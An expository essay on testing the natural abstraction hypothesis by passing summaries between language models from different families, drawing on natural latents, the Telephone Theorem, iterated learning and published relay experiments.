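# Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis with chains of summaries passed between different AI models

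## The natural abstraction hypothesis and the idea of testing it with summaries

The natural abstraction hypothesis is the claim that the world has compact high-level summaries and that a wide variety of minds learn and use roughly the same ones. John Wentworth, a researcher in AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), has developed it since about 2020, mostly in online essays. One way to test it would use language models as the minds. For example, one model could summarise a long report on a river flood. A second model, from a different developer, would summarise that summary without seeing the report, and the two would keep taking turns for twenty steps. Researchers would then examine what the final summary retains and compare it with one produced from the same report by another pair of unrelated models. If the hypothesis holds, the final summaries should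 share much of their content, because the flood itself would largely determine what is worth keeping.

The sequence of texts is a *chain*, and the report is its *source text*. The *end state* is the text, or spread of texts, that the chain produces once its content stops changing systematically. A *family* is a group of models that share a developer's training data, methods or ancestry, such as the Llama or Qwen models.

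The hypothesis matters for alignment because people value high-level things, such as trees and other people, rather than particular arrangements of particles. A machine whose concepts matched human ones would be easier to instruct and inspect. In *Natural Abstractions*, a long review of Wentworth's programme, Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023) add that if AI systems do not share human concepts by default, more research effort should go into making them do so.

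Some evidence favours convergence. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, point out that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, which would be impossible if they had to search every conceivable meaning, and that neural networks seem to contain much structure that humans can interpret. Chan, Lang and Jenner find the evidence more mixed. They cite work in which separate training runs of BERT, an early language model, generalised differently to new tasks, and other work in which networks with the same architecture and data order learned different representations.

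### Three sub-claims

Wentworth divides the hypothesis into three parts:

- **Abstractability.** For most physical systems, the information that matters far away fits into a summary with far fewer dimensions than the system itself. A gear contains an enormous number of atoms, but to predict the rest of the gearbox one needs only its angle of rotation.
- **Human-compatibility.** These summaries are the abstractions that people use in everyday thought and language.
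- **Convergence.** A wide variety of cognitive architectures learn and use approximately the same summaries.

A chain of summaries provides evidence mainly about convergence, and only through the models' outputs. When a reader asked Wentworth whether matching predictions and recommendations would count as convergence, he said no. The hypothesis concerns the structures that systems use internally, and two systems can behave identically while working quite differently inside. If chains from unrelated models end with the same content, shared internal concepts are one possible explanation among several.

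Chains of summaries can test human-compatibility only weakly. Readers can judge whether a person would recognise the contents of an end state as the point of the report, but the models learned from human writing and answer in human language, so recognisable output was nearly certain before anyone ran the experiment. The chains mostly cannot test abstractability, because they start from an abstraction that a person has already made and compress it further. The writer of a report on a flood, for example, has already left out the positions of the water molecules.

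How closely two end states would have to agree depends on another part of Wentworth's account, his expectation that the space of natural abstractions is roughly discrete. On this view, a mind either has the concept of a tree or lacks it, and no other natural concept lies arbitrarily close to "tree". Chan, Lang and Jenner illustrate the alternative with a gear. One mind could track the gear's speed and temperature separately while another tracked a weighted mixture of the two, and varying the weights gives an endless family of slightly different abstractions. Two chains should often keep exactly the same items if abstractions are discrete, but if they are continuous, the chains could keep closely similar items without any of them matching exactly. No theorem so far settles which view is right.

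The essay *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* proposes a weaker alternative to Wentworth's hypothesis, comparing shared concepts to the body shape that sharks, ichthyosaurs and dolphins evolved separately. Similar pressures in similar environments produce similar results, but this convergence, even when real and useful, can break down if the architecture or the training changes. Today's language models all learn to predict human text, so agreement between their end states would fit this view as well as Wentworth's.

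### Natural latents

A latent variable is a quantity that nobody observes directly and that a model uses to explain what people do observe. Wentworth and Lorell call a latent variable *natural* over the parts of a system when it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation.** Given the latent, the parts are independent. Someone who knows it learns nothing more about one part by examining another.
- **Redundancy.** Each part, taken alone, is enough to determine the latent.

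Their standard example is a gas at thermal equilibrium, divided into chunks that lie some distance apart. Temperature satisfies redundancy because it can be estimated very precisely from any one chunk. It satisfies mediation because someone who knows the temperature learns almost nothing about the motion of the molecules in one chunk from the detailed motion in another. Temperature is therefore a natural latent over the chunks, at least approximately. For approximate cases, Wentworth and Lorell measure the error in bits. Redundancy holds to within ε bits if at most ε bits of uncertainty about the latent remain after one sees any single part.

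The strict redundancy condition is demanding. A looser version requires only that one can recover the latent when any one part is missing, and Wentworth and Lorell use it informally for a thousand rolls of a biased die. A single roll doesn't reveal the bias, but any 999 rolls give nearly the same estimate of it. Wentworth and Lorell then recommend treating the rolls as two blocks of 500, which gives better error bounds. With only two parts, the strict and loose versions are the same, because removing one part leaves one.

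Texts also have parts, such as paragraphs. In a report on a flood, almost any paragraph shows that the subject is a flood, while the name of the mayor's deputy may appear only once. The flood is therefore a candidate for a natural latent over the paragraphs, and the name is not. A good summariser would keep the flood and drop the name, but would also keep the number of deaths, even if it appeared only once. A chain of summaries can therefore preserve information either because it is redundant across the text or because it is important to readers.

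Wentworth and Lorell's main result concerns translation between two agents, Alice and Bob, who make exactly the same predictions about two parts of the world. Each agent explains the connection between those parts with a latent that satisfies mediation, but their latents may otherwise be completely different. Alice can be certain that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent Bob uses, if and only if hers is natural. Anyone who knew the value of Bob's latent could then work out the value of Alice's.

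Bob's latent mediates between the two parts, so it must contain everything they have in common. That includes Alice's latent, because either part alone determines it. Conversely, Bob could use either whole part as his latent, because each part trivially mediates between itself and the other. Alice can therefore guarantee that Bob's latent determines hers, whatever he chooses, only if each part alone determines hers, which is the redundancy condition. When both agents have natural latents, each latent determines the other.

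The result tolerates small errors. In a worked example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias a thousand times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then repeats this with another thousand flips. The two majorities nearly always match. Seeing one batch leaves an average of about 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the other batch's majority, and the theorem then guarantees that the bias determines the majority to within about 0.12 bits.

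Its assumptions are harder to satisfy with language models. The agents must already make the same predictions about the parts and agree on how to divide the world into them. Models from different families make similar but not identical predictions about text. A natural latent may also not exist. An exact one requires a quantity that each part determines with certainty and that, once known, leaves the parts independent of one another, and many systems have no such quantity.

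### The Telephone Theorem

An earlier result of Wentworth's comes closer in form to a chain of summaries. It takes its name from the game in which players whisper a message down a line. The argument goes as follows:

1. Take a Markov chain, that is, a sequence of states M₀, M₁, M₂ and so on, in which each state depends on the earlier ones only through the one just before it. In the game, the fifth player hears only the fourth.
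2. For each state, measure its mutual information with the start, I(M₀; Mₙ). This is the number of bits by which knowledge of Mₙ reduces uncertainty about M₀. Along a Markov chain it can never rise, since no player can recover anything about the original message that the previous player failed to pass on.
3. It cannot fall below zero either. A quantity that never rises and has a floor must level off.
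4. Once it is level, neighbouring states carry the same information about the start. Leon Lang, in *Making the Telephone Theorem and Its Proof Precise*, shows that this happens exactly when neighbouring states support the same conclusions: for any two values that can occur together, the probabilities they give for the possible starting messages are equal.
5. Those probabilities are then a quantity on which neighbouring states agree, in other words a conserved quantity, and it carries all the information about the start that remains.

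Wentworth's physical example is a sealed box of gas, where the states are snapshots of the molecules at successive times. Collisions amplify tiny uncertainties until nobody could reconstruct the original positions and velocities. The energy, number of molecules and volume stay the same, and people use these quantities to describe a gas.

An unpublished toy calculation shows the levelling-off in numbers. It starts with two random bits. Each step copies one bit perfectly and flips the other with a probability of 10 per cent. Information about the starting bits falls from 2 bits to 1.53 after one step, 1.08 after five, 1.01 after ten and 1.0001 after twenty. The copied bit is the conserved quantity, and it is conserved only because the channel's rule copies that bit and not the other.

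Wentworth sums up the theorem as showing that information is, in the long run, either perfectly conserved or completely lost. In their appendix, *Overview of John's writing on natural abstractions*, Chan, Lang and Jenner warn that readers can easily take too much from this, since neighbouring states need never match exactly. In Wentworth's own example, someone cuts two pieces of string to the length of a first piece, with a small error each time, throws the first away, then cuts two more to match each of those, and so on. No layer exactly matches the next in any respect, yet the average length still estimates the original about as well as one direct measurement would.

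The appendix also explains that the theorem cannot show that what survives is compact, because it holds for a chain that preserves everything as well as for one that preserves nothing. Wentworth at times cited the theorem as evidence of compactness, but he later conceded that he had claimed too much.

Lang's first reaction was that the mathematics was close to tautological. In a summary he called uncharitable, he said that the probabilities the current state gives for the start are enough to predict the start as well as the current state allows, which is true more or less by definition. He added that nobody can keep losing information forever. He granted that tautologies can have interesting structure and that the proof was not trivial to him. But he saw no way to get from those probabilities to something like a temperature, an average or the length of a message, and he had no idea how to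 find such quantities in general. He also observed that the theorem is only about predicting the start of the chain, whereas a useful abstraction should help predict many different distant things.

The objection looks sound, but it does not undermine the experiment, because running a chain is a way to find out what a process conserves when nobody can derive it.

Chan, Lang and Jenner raise a related objection that affects the design more directly. The theorem concerns an infinite limit, but most abstractions that people care about apply at finite distances. For example, the speed of a gear matters to someone a few feet away but is irrelevant in another galaxy. Wentworth agreed, and replied that he had been working on finite versions for a couple of months. A chain of twenty summaries is also finite, so the objection applies to it too. The appendix suggests looking for plateaus, stretches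 of a chain over which the information about the start hardly falls, and an experimenter could at least try to measure those.

### From layers of a physical system to summarisers

Each model in a chain of summaries receives only the previous text and a fixed instruction, so each text depends on the earlier ones only through the one just before it. This is the Markov condition, and it guarantees, without any experiment, that information about the source text never increases along the chain and eventually levels off, whichever models are used.

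The difficulty is that the summariser partly determines which quantities survive a chain of summaries, whereas in a box of gas the laws of physics determine this. If a program replaced every text with a string of full stops, one for each sentence it received, its chain would conserve the number of sentences perfectly. The Telephone Theorem would apply to that chain, but nobody would call the number of sentences a natural abstraction of, say, a flood described in the original text. Real models summarise more sensibly, but each may still favour certain kinds of content, such as figures over lessons or causes over consequences, and a chain applies those preferences repeatedly. Wentworth holds that naturalness belongs to the system and not to the minds that study it, so on his view content that survives only because of such preferences would not count as a natural abstraction.

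A language model can also write a sentence that the previous text does not support, whereas molecules in a sealed, insulated box cannot create energy. Later models can then pass that sentence on faithfully. Suppose that every chain, whatever its source text, ended with a remark on the value of being prepared. The remark would be stable but would carry no information about the source. The theorem covers only information about the start, so an experimenter has to measure separately whether content is stable and whether it came from the source. How quickly a chain loses information about its source depends on its transition kernel, the rule that gives the probability of each possible next text given the current one.

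Wentworth and Lorell come closest to connecting the two settings. They consider a Markov chain whose state splits, over some number of steps, into a component that almost certainly stays the same and a component that the process thoroughly scrambles. The constant component should then be an approximate natural latent between the initial and final states, because one can determine it from either state and nothing else connects them. Wentworth and Lorell do not apply this to summaries, but if it carries over, whatever a chain preserves from the report to the twentieth summary is approximately a natural latent between those two texts.

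But that latent is natural only relative to the joint distribution of the two texts, meaning the probability of each pairing of report and final summary. The summariser helped to produce that distribution, and a different model produces a different one. The agents then no longer agree in their predictions, as the guarantee of translation requires. The theory therefore does not predict that the chains of two different models will keep the same content, and this has to be tested by running them. This is also why a chain switches between model families, so that content favoured by one model must also be kept by a model that may not favour it.

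### The missing tests

Wentworth announced a project to test the hypothesis in April 2021. Its eventual aim was an algorithm that would find the natural abstractions in any environment and present them in a standard form. In March 2023 Chan, Lang and Jenner complained that major empirical tests were still missing, more than three years after the work had begun. This worried them because Wentworth regards the hypothesis as mainly an empirical claim and had sounded optimistic three times in 2021 about running experiments soon. They thought interpretability research, which studies the insides of trained networks, was already making progress on the same question without his theory.

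The appendix quotes Wentworth's account of some results he had not written up. An attempt to compute natural abstractions in the Game of Life, a simulation in which simple rules switch the cells of a grid on and off, basically failed. An attempt on a neural network that generates images worked quite well, in what he called a "local" sense.

He replied to the complaint that he was trying to reach the right answers quickly, not to assemble an impressive, defensible proof, and that he ran experiments insofar as they helped with that. The previous summer he had made some fairly simple checks on networks trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. He added that, for the details he was still working out, it is hard to tell whether an experiment measures the right thing. The same worry applies in full to summary chains. His defence is reasonable for an early theory, but his approach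 left outsiders with very little to check. One of the three critics later still stood by the criticisms and had the impression that people discussed natural abstractions much less than before.

In the appendix to their critique, Chan, Lang and Jenner also sketched an experiment that resembles a chain of summaries. They would train a model to predict each pixel of a handwritten digit from all the others, then take an image and redraw it one pixel at a time from the model's predictions, for many rounds. Any information that only one pixel carried would disappear. They hoped that the digit's value and some of its style would remain, because many pixels carry them jointly. They offered the idea only as a starting point and listed several problems with it, including that if the model is a poor approximation to real handwriting, what survives may reflect the model rather than the digits.

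As of October 2026, no known study runs the full summary design, in which models from different families take turns along a chain and the end states reached by different pairs are compared. A small or recent preprint could have been missed. Some papers with similar names have other purposes. *Chain of Summaries* (Brach and Galke Poech, 2025) improves a single summary of a web page by repeatedly asking what it fails to answer. *Simple, Scalable Reasoning via Iterated Summarization* describes models that summarise their own reasoning so that they can work on a problem for longer than their input limit would otherwise allow.

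Two other papers run parts of the design. *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, by Mohamed, Geng and colleagues, sent texts through chains of translations and found that distortion builds up. The amount depends on the languages and the complexity of the chain, and careful prompting reduces it. But a translator should preserve everything, so these chains don't force a choice about what to keep, as summaries do. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* borrows its method from research on how stories change as people retell them. It passed texts from one language-model agent to the next and found attractors, states towards which the texts drift, with a stronger pull when the instructions were more open-ended. It tracked toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length, which describe a text's style more than its content, so the results don't show which facts about a flood, for example, would remain at the end.

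## What one model's repeated summaries settle on

Researchers need to know what each model does alone before they can interpret a chain that switches between models. A single-model chain that starts from the report on a river flood might settle on a few sentences that still describe the flood, or on sentences that the model would have reached from almost any report. Researchers can't tell which has happened from the last few summaries of just one chain.

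### Fixed points, cycles and closed sets

The transition kernel K(y | x) is the probability that text y follows text x. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (Geng, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) defines it for a fixed model, prompt and decoding setting (the rule for picking each word from the probabilities the model computes). Changing any of these changes the kernel, so the prompts "summarise this in fifty words" and "pass on the important points" create different chains even with the same model.

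To find the probability of going from x to z in two steps, one multiplies K(y | x) by K(z | y) for each text y that could come between them, then adds up the results. Repeating the calculation gives the spread of texts after any number of steps. Because a model's answers have a maximum length, the number of possible texts is finite, though enormous, and the standard theory of finite Markov chains applies. It distinguishes several ways of settling:

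- **Fixed point.** A text that the model always returns unchanged, so that K(x | x) = 1.
- **Cycle.** A series of texts that the chain repeats in the same order for ever.
- **Recurrent class.** A set of texts that the chain cannot leave once it has entered, and in which every text can eventually lead to every other. Fixed points and cycles are the simplest examples. Texts outside all such sets are *transient*, because the chain sooner or later leaves them for good.
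- **Stationary distribution.** A set of probabilities π for the texts that another step leaves unchanged: π(y) is the sum of K(y | x)π(x) over all x. The text itself may go on changing, but the chance of finding any particular text does not.

Under *greedy decoding*, the model always picks the most probable next word, so a given text always gets the same summary, apart from small numerical differences between runs. There are only finitely many texts, so the chain must eventually return to an earlier one and repeat from there. Each source text therefore leads to exactly one fixed point or cycle.

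Greedy chains sort the sources into groups according to the cycle they end in. Suppose a thousand news reports go through greedy chains, and forty of them, all about floods, end in the same cycle. After enough steps, the chain's text no longer shows which of the forty reports it came from, only that it came from one of them. We can read this grouping as the model's abstraction, because it keeps the differences between groups and discards the differences within them. The group is also the conserved quantity that the Telephone Theorem guarantees. If there are eight groups, it carries at most three bits of information about the source.

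Two chains can settle into alternating between the same two texts but be at opposite points in the cycle, so their twentieth texts differ. Researchers should therefore compare the set of texts each chain ends up repeating, not just single texts.

A grouping would also be useless if the model copied its input, which would put every report in its own group, or if it always gave the same reply, which would put all the reports in one group.

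When the model picks words at random according to their probabilities, a chain of summaries from one source can end in any of several closed sets. The source then determines only the probability of ending in each. For example, a source might have a 70 per cent chance of ending in a set of summaries about the flood damage and a 30 per cent chance of ending in a set about the rescue. Two sources belong to the same group if they have the same probability of ending in each set.

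### When every source leads to the same end

If every text can eventually lead to every other, the grouping disappears because all texts belong to a single recurrent class. Suppose the chain is also *aperiodic*, meaning that the numbers of steps it can take to return to a text are not all multiples of some number greater than one, as they are in a two-step cycle. The distribution of texts then approaches the same stationary distribution from every source, so the end state contains no information about the source.

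To see why, suppose one model runs two chains, one starting from a report on a flood and the other from a report on a fire. Suppose also that, whatever texts the chains currently hold, the distributions of their next texts overlap by at least some fraction δ > 0. We can then link the random draws so that, at each step, both chains produce the same text with probability at least δ, without changing how either chain behaves on its own. Once the texts match, the chains can share all later draws and remain identical. The probability that they still differ after n steps is at most (1 − δ)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows.

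Ordinary random sampling meets both conditions. A language model gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a score, and an exponential function turns the scores into probabilities, which are never exactly zero. Any text can therefore be followed by any other text or by a copy of itself. For example, a recipe for soup could follow a summary of a flood. Strictly speaking, a chain sampled this way has no lasting abstraction, and its end state depends only on the model, the prompt and the decoding setting.

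Many decoding settings discard the least likely tokens, which makes some transitions impossible and may create closed sets again. Geng and colleagues used such a setting, and point out that their chains are not guaranteed to have a single recurrent class or to be aperiodic.

The theory is less discouraging when we consider how long the loss takes. In *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, Griffiths and Kalish (2007) work through a chain with two states. Their states are languages, but the same calculation applies to two sets of summaries, one about floods and one about fires. Let a be the probability per step of moving from flood to fire, and b the probability of moving back. In the long run, the chain spends a share b/(a + b) of its time in the flood set. The difference between a chain that started with a flood and one that started with a fire is multiplied at each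 step by 1 − a − b, the second eigenvalue of the transition matrix.

If a and b are both one in a million, 99.996 per cent of the difference remains after twenty steps, and half of it remains after about 350,000. Other details can vanish quickly. If the influence of the original wording halves at every step, only about a millionth of it is left after twenty. The summary at that point will still mention the flood, but no longer in the report's wording.

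This is the kind of plateau that Chan, Lang and Jenner suggested looking for. With random sampling, the closed sets are in practice long-lived rather than permanent, so any statement about what a chain preserves should include a number of steps. There may also be no clear plateau. If some details last five steps, others ten and others thirty, the content shrinks gradually, and the choice of when to read it is arbitrary.

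### Convergence to the prior

Research on how languages change suggests another explanation for what a chain settles on. In *iterated learning*, a learner hears some sentences, guesses which language produced them and then produces new sentences for the next learner. Griffiths and Kalish analysed Bayesian learners who share a *prior*, the probability they give to each hypothesis before seeing any data. Each learner uses Bayes' rule to combine the prior with the data into a *posterior* probability for each hypothesis, then picks a hypothesis at random according to those probabilities. Griffiths and Kalish proved that the stationary distribution of the hypotheses is the prior. The chain converges to this distribution from any starting point if it has a single recurrent class and is aperiodic.

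In the proof, suppose that one learner's hypothesis is a random draw from the prior, and that the learner produces data from it. The next learner uses Bayes' rule to calculate the exact probability that each hypothesis produced those data, then picks a hypothesis in proportion to these probabilities. This hypothesis is also a random draw from the prior. Intuitively, the prior influences every step of the chain, while the original data directly influence only the first.

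Suppose, for example, that either bad weather (A) or neglected flood defences (B) caused a flood. Each learner has a prior of 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B. It picks a cause and writes a summary that matches that cause 90 per cent of the time.

1. After reading a summary that points to A, the next learner gives A a probability of (0.9 × 0.8) / (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2) = 0.72/0.74, or about 0.973.
2. After reading a summary that points to B, the learner gives A a probability of (0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.08/0.26, or about 0.308.
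3. If the previous learner picked A, the next one therefore picks A with a probability of 0.9 × 0.973 + 0.1 × 0.308, or about 0.906. If the previous learner picked B, the probability is 0.1 × 0.973 + 0.9 × 0.308, or about 0.374.
4. The long-run share s of learners who pick A must satisfy s = 0.906s + 0.374(1 − s). Without rounding, the solution is exactly 0.8.

| Steps | Probability of A, starting from A | Probability of A, starting from B |
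|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.906 | 0.374 |
| 2 | 0.857 | 0.573 |
| 5 | 0.809 | 0.766 |
| 10 | 0.800 | 0.799 |

After ten steps, summaries give the weather as the cause about 80 per cent of the time, whether the chain began with the weather or with neglected defences. More reliable summaries only delay this. If they match the chosen cause 99 per cent of the time, a chain that began with neglected defences has a 57 per cent chance of giving the weather as the cause after twenty steps, but the long-run share is still 80 per cent.

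This result assumes that learners choose at random. Griffiths and Kalish found that when learners always choose the most probable hypothesis, the outcome depends on both the prior and the amount of information that passes between them. In the example, where the prior for A is 0.8 and reliability is 90 per cent, such learners believe whatever the summary suggests. Each step then has a 10 per cent chance of swapping the cause, so the long-run share of A is 0.5. If reliability falls to 75 per cent, the prior outweighs any single summary, so every learner chooses A and the share is 1. A model under greedy decoding may resemble these learners more than those who choose at random, so its end state need not match its prior.

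Kalish and his colleagues (2007) ran a chain in which people learned a mathematical function from examples that earlier participants had produced, and the chain converged as the theory predicts. The same framework explains how small biases grow as people pass on culture. *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* applies it to language models, and experiments with various models supported its predictions.

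Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, used the theorem to measure a model's priors. In one task they told GPT-4 the current age of a random man and asked it to predict his age at death. A program then picked a new age at random between 1 and the prediction and put it into the next prompt. They ran 100 chains of 12 steps for each task, with the temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are, set to 1. By their estimate, the predictions settled after 2 steps for lifespans, 10 for the length of poems and 11 for films' box-office takings.

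Zhu and Griffiths compared GPT-4's priors by eye with published graphs from earlier experiments on people and found them similar, except for the reigns of pharaohs, which people tend to overestimate and GPT-4 predicted more accurately. They also used the priors they had recovered for the strength of causes to predict GPT-4's other judgements about causes. The correlation was 0.86 for causes that produce an effect and 0.79 for causes that prevent one, modest gains over the 0.85 and 0.72 achieved by a prior that treats all strengths as equally likely. They acknowledge that the method assumes language models act as approximately Bayesian agents.

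### False priors and a test with different starts

Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, challenged that assumption with one of Zhu and Griffiths' own tasks. GPT-4 saw the results of ten coin flips and predicted the number of heads in 100 more. A program then generated ten new flips at the predicted rate for the next round. The chains drifted towards all heads or all tails, which seemed to show that GPT-4's prior was that nearly all coins are extremely biased.

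Cui and Yu showed that a model with no such prior could produce the same pattern. Suppose the model just scales up what it sees, so three heads out of ten becomes a prediction of 30 out of 100. The random flips move the number up and down until they give ten heads or none, and from then on nothing changes. On average the number of heads stays where it started, so a chain that begins with three heads ends in all heads 30 per cent of the time. Cui and Yu call the resulting distribution a "false prior". The chain is also a simple case of the grouping by probabilities described above, since it has two fixed points and the start determines only the chance of reaching each.

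Their remedy is to vary the start and compare the end states. If the model samples from a posterior, the end state should be the same every time. They tried this on six models:

- GPT-4o-mini's end state in the coin task depended on the start, and closely followed the pattern that simple scaling up predicts.
- Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1 70B reached the same distribution from every start, and it was not concentrated at the extremes. The two Claude models centred on half heads.
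- GPT-4o ended at nearly all heads from every start.
- In the lifespan task, every model reached similar distributions from different starts.

The GPT-4o result is a reason for caution about reading an end state as a belief. Cui and Yu found that the model avoided predicting zero heads, so the chain could get stuck only at the other extreme, all heads. They attribute the near-certainty of heads to the procedure and do not think that GPT-4o expects coins to land heads every time. An end state that is the same for every source is a property of the kernel, but it may still be a poor guide to how the model would answer if asked directly.

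In a chain of summaries, unlike in either task, a model can copy a sentence such as "the river burst its banks" word for word, and the sentence can survive for as long as each model copies it. Zhu and Griffiths' program keeps only a single number from each answer and adds fresh randomness before the next prompt. The theorem about priors is therefore most relevant where a summary leaves a gap and the model fills it with what it expects. For instance, if one step drops the cause of the flood and a later step supplies one, the new cause comes from the model. A chain can therefore keep some details by copying while others drift towards the prior.

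*Language evolution is shaped by the structure of the world* (Perfors and Navarro, 2011) describes another way a chain can avoid ending at the prior alone. In Griffiths and Kalish's analysis, a language carries no assumptions about which events are common. Perfors and Navarro dropped this condition and had every learner see new events from the world. The end state then depends on the structure of the world as well as on the prior.

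They tested the idea with squares that varied in size and shade. Participants learned invented words for the squares and passed them on, in two chains of twenty people per condition. The words came to separate large squares from small ones when the squares formed two clusters by size, and dark from light when they formed two clusters by shade. Agreement with the expected division was about 0.7, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. The results were consistent, but two chains per condition is very little evidence.

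Later models in a chain of summaries have no such contact with the world, so after the first step the world can influence the summaries only through the text or through what the models learned in training. This limits how far Perfors and Navarro's result can support the natural abstraction hypothesis here, unless an experimenter gives later models new reports on the same event.

### What happens when models reword their own text

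Most experiments on single-model chains have used paraphrasing. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had eight models paraphrase 1,000 English sentences for fifteen rounds, rewording the previous result each time. At each round, the researchers generated ten candidates and kept the most probable. The texts soon began to alternate between two versions, with each paraphrase closely resembling the one from two rounds earlier.

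They measured this with a score equal to 1 minus the average edit distance between texts two rounds apart, where the distance runs from 0 for identical texts to 1 for completely different ones. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.83, Qwen2.5-7B 0.86 and Llama 3 70B only 0.60. The edit distance between an ordinary single paraphrase and its input was 0.68. A high score doesn't prove a cycle by itself, because a text that never changes would also score 1. But their comparison of every round with every other shows the alternation, with odd rounds resembling one another and even rounds doing the same.

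The alternation persisted when Wang and colleagues raised the temperature or made small edits to the text after each round. Replacing 5 per cent of the words with synonyms lowered the score only from 0.77 to 0.73, while swapping words around lowered it to 0.62. The cycles behave like attractors, since the chain tends to return to them after a small change. Choosing the most probable candidate probably strengthened the effect, and picking one at random weakened it.

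They attribute the cycles to paraphrasing being reversible. If B is a good paraphrase of A, then A is a good paraphrase of B, and a model that has just turned A into B can easily turn it back. They also measured how improbable each text was, given the one that followed it. At first the models gave a low probability to recovering the previous text, but this soon became about as likely as producing the next one. Other reversible tasks, including polishing a text and translating it back and forth, also produced cycles, with scores between 0.65 and 0.87.

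Summarising can't be reversed while the text is still getting shorter, because many different reports share the same short summary. But a summary may become so short that the model cuts nothing more. Further summaries are then much like paraphrases, and the wording may start to alternate. Such a cycle would be little evidence about abstraction. Wang and colleagues found that the models with the strongest cycles also tended to preserve meaning best, which suggests that each sentence settled into its own cycle with most of its content intact. Researchers have to look at the content that the alternating texts share to find out what a summary chain has kept.

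Geng and colleagues also studied paraphrasing, comparing greedy decoding with random sampling. They took the first sentence of 150 documents from each of three collections (summaries of books, film scripts and BBC news) and ran four models on them for fifty steps. Under greedy decoding, the chains usually reached a fixed point or a short cycle within a few steps. In one example, Qwen2.5-7B alternated between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue". Llama 3.1 8B changed "we" to "the story" at the first step, then alternated between "story" and "narrative". It never returned to "we", a small example of a chain permanently losing a detail.

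Random sampling gave very different results. Geng and colleagues extended the GPT-4o-mini chains to 500 steps at a temperature of 0.7. Chains that began with a film script had produced an average of 24 distinct sentences after 50 steps and 104 after 500. Chains that began with a news story had produced 31 and 163. Between 66 and 76 per cent of the chains, depending on the collection, still produced at least one new sentence during the last 50 steps. Only 5 to 11 per cent had narrowed to three or fewer sentences.

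They also tried to estimate the kernel of each chain. They counted transitions among the sentences that appeared at least five times in the first half, typically ten or eleven, and treated all other sentences as a single extra state. From these counts they calculated a stationary distribution and compared it with the second half of the same chain. It predicted the sentence frequencies there less accurately than the first-half frequencies did, so they concluded that the chains had not reached a stationary regime after 500 steps. A chain of twenty summaries with random sampling is therefore unlikely to reach one either, at least in its exact wording.

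Geng and colleagues counted two sentences as the same only if every character matched, so adding a comma made a new sentence. By that standard, a chain could produce new sentences forever while its content stayed the same. In a separate test with 450 paragraphs, whole paragraphs rarely repeated within fifty steps, although individual sentences often did. Multi-sentence summaries would probably behave the same way, which is a practical reason to define the end state by content.

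The sequence of full texts satisfies the Markov condition, but the sequence of their contents may not, because what the next model keeps can depend on wording as well as content. For example, two summaries can contain the same five facts, but one may put the death toll in a subordinate clause, where the next model is more likely to drop it. Researchers can still measure how much content survives, but they cannot assume that a kernel built only from lists of facts will predict the chain.

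### A hundred relays through one model

In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) ran the closest existing experiment to a single-model chain of summaries. For each starting text, they ran 100 separate chains of 100 steps using Gemini 3.0 Flash, a Google model. They told the model to share the important parts of the text with the next AI agent but did not set a length, so it could repeat everything.

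One source was an invented 195-word news article about a city's plan to renovate three libraries. Ghafouri and Ferrara marked 26 items in it, including names, dates, sums of money and quotations. After 100 steps, an average of 8.8 items remained and the text had shrunk to about 50 words. Most of the loss happened in the first twenty steps. The number then stayed close to nine for about eighty steps, as it should on a plateau. When they asked the model at the end to rewrite the text for a human reader, the number hardly changed.

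The name of the city, Riverside, survived in every chain. The sum of money and the quantities, such as the number of libraries, also tended to survive. The result of the council's vote survived in 30 per cent of chains. Percentages, quotations and expressions of doubt mostly disappeared within one to three steps.

Riverside appears only once in the article, so redundancy within the text cannot explain why it lasted. Each percentage also appears only once, and most of them were lost. The summaries seem to have kept the details the model treated as important to a news story, which likely include a place name. This is evidence against treating everything that survives as a natural latent over the source's paragraphs.

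The chains ended with several different sets of items, even though they all started from the same article and the same model performed every step under the same instruction. The City Council, the only organisation named in the article, remained in half of them. Anyone who ran only one chain per report could easily mistake this variation for a difference between reports or between models.

A second experiment started from ten short texts that gave the same facts about artificial sweeteners and weight with different degrees of confidence, from very hesitant to absolutely certain. Their assertiveness ranged from 2.4 to 7.2 on a scale from 0 to 10. After 100 steps, all ten had moved to about 4.4, and the variance between the ten averages had fallen by 98.5 per cent.

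This looks very much like convergence to a prior, but the final scores still depended slightly on the sources. The texts that began as assertive ended at an average of 4.54 and the hesitant ones at 4.29, a difference too large to put down to chance. If the scores follow roughly a bell curve, someone who saw one final score and guessed whether its source came from the more assertive half would be right only about 59 per cent of the time. The difference might also fade with more steps. All ten texts were about sweeteners, so the experiment cannot show whether 4.4 is the model's default for everything or only for that subject.

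The results for emotion were less clear-cut. Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote five versions of a social media post about a new job, each more emotionally intense than the last, and a language model rated them on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Version | Intensity at the start | Intensity after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | 2.30 | 1.06 |
| Low | 3.16 | 1.83 |
| Medium | 4.02 | 3.17 |
| High | 5.05 | 1.50 |
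| Very high | 6.75 | 3.65 |

All five versions became calmer, but they did not converge on one level, and the high-intensity version ended calmer than the low-intensity one. The end state still depended on the source but did not preserve the original order. There was only one text for each level, so an accident of phrasing in the fourth post could be responsible. Whatever the reason, a chain can retain information about its source in a form that a reader would not recognise. Different end states for different sources are therefore not enough to show that the chain has kept the property the experimenter had in mind.

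A balanced text on data privacy presented three points of view, and on average fewer than one survived the chain. Most of this loss came in the first twenty steps. Over the whole chain, the share of words such as "framework" and "pillars" rose from 3.4 to 5.9 per cent, and numbered lists appeared although the source had none. A chain can thus stop losing points of view while its style keeps changing. The lists are also stable content that the model added itself, which a count of surviving facts would miss.

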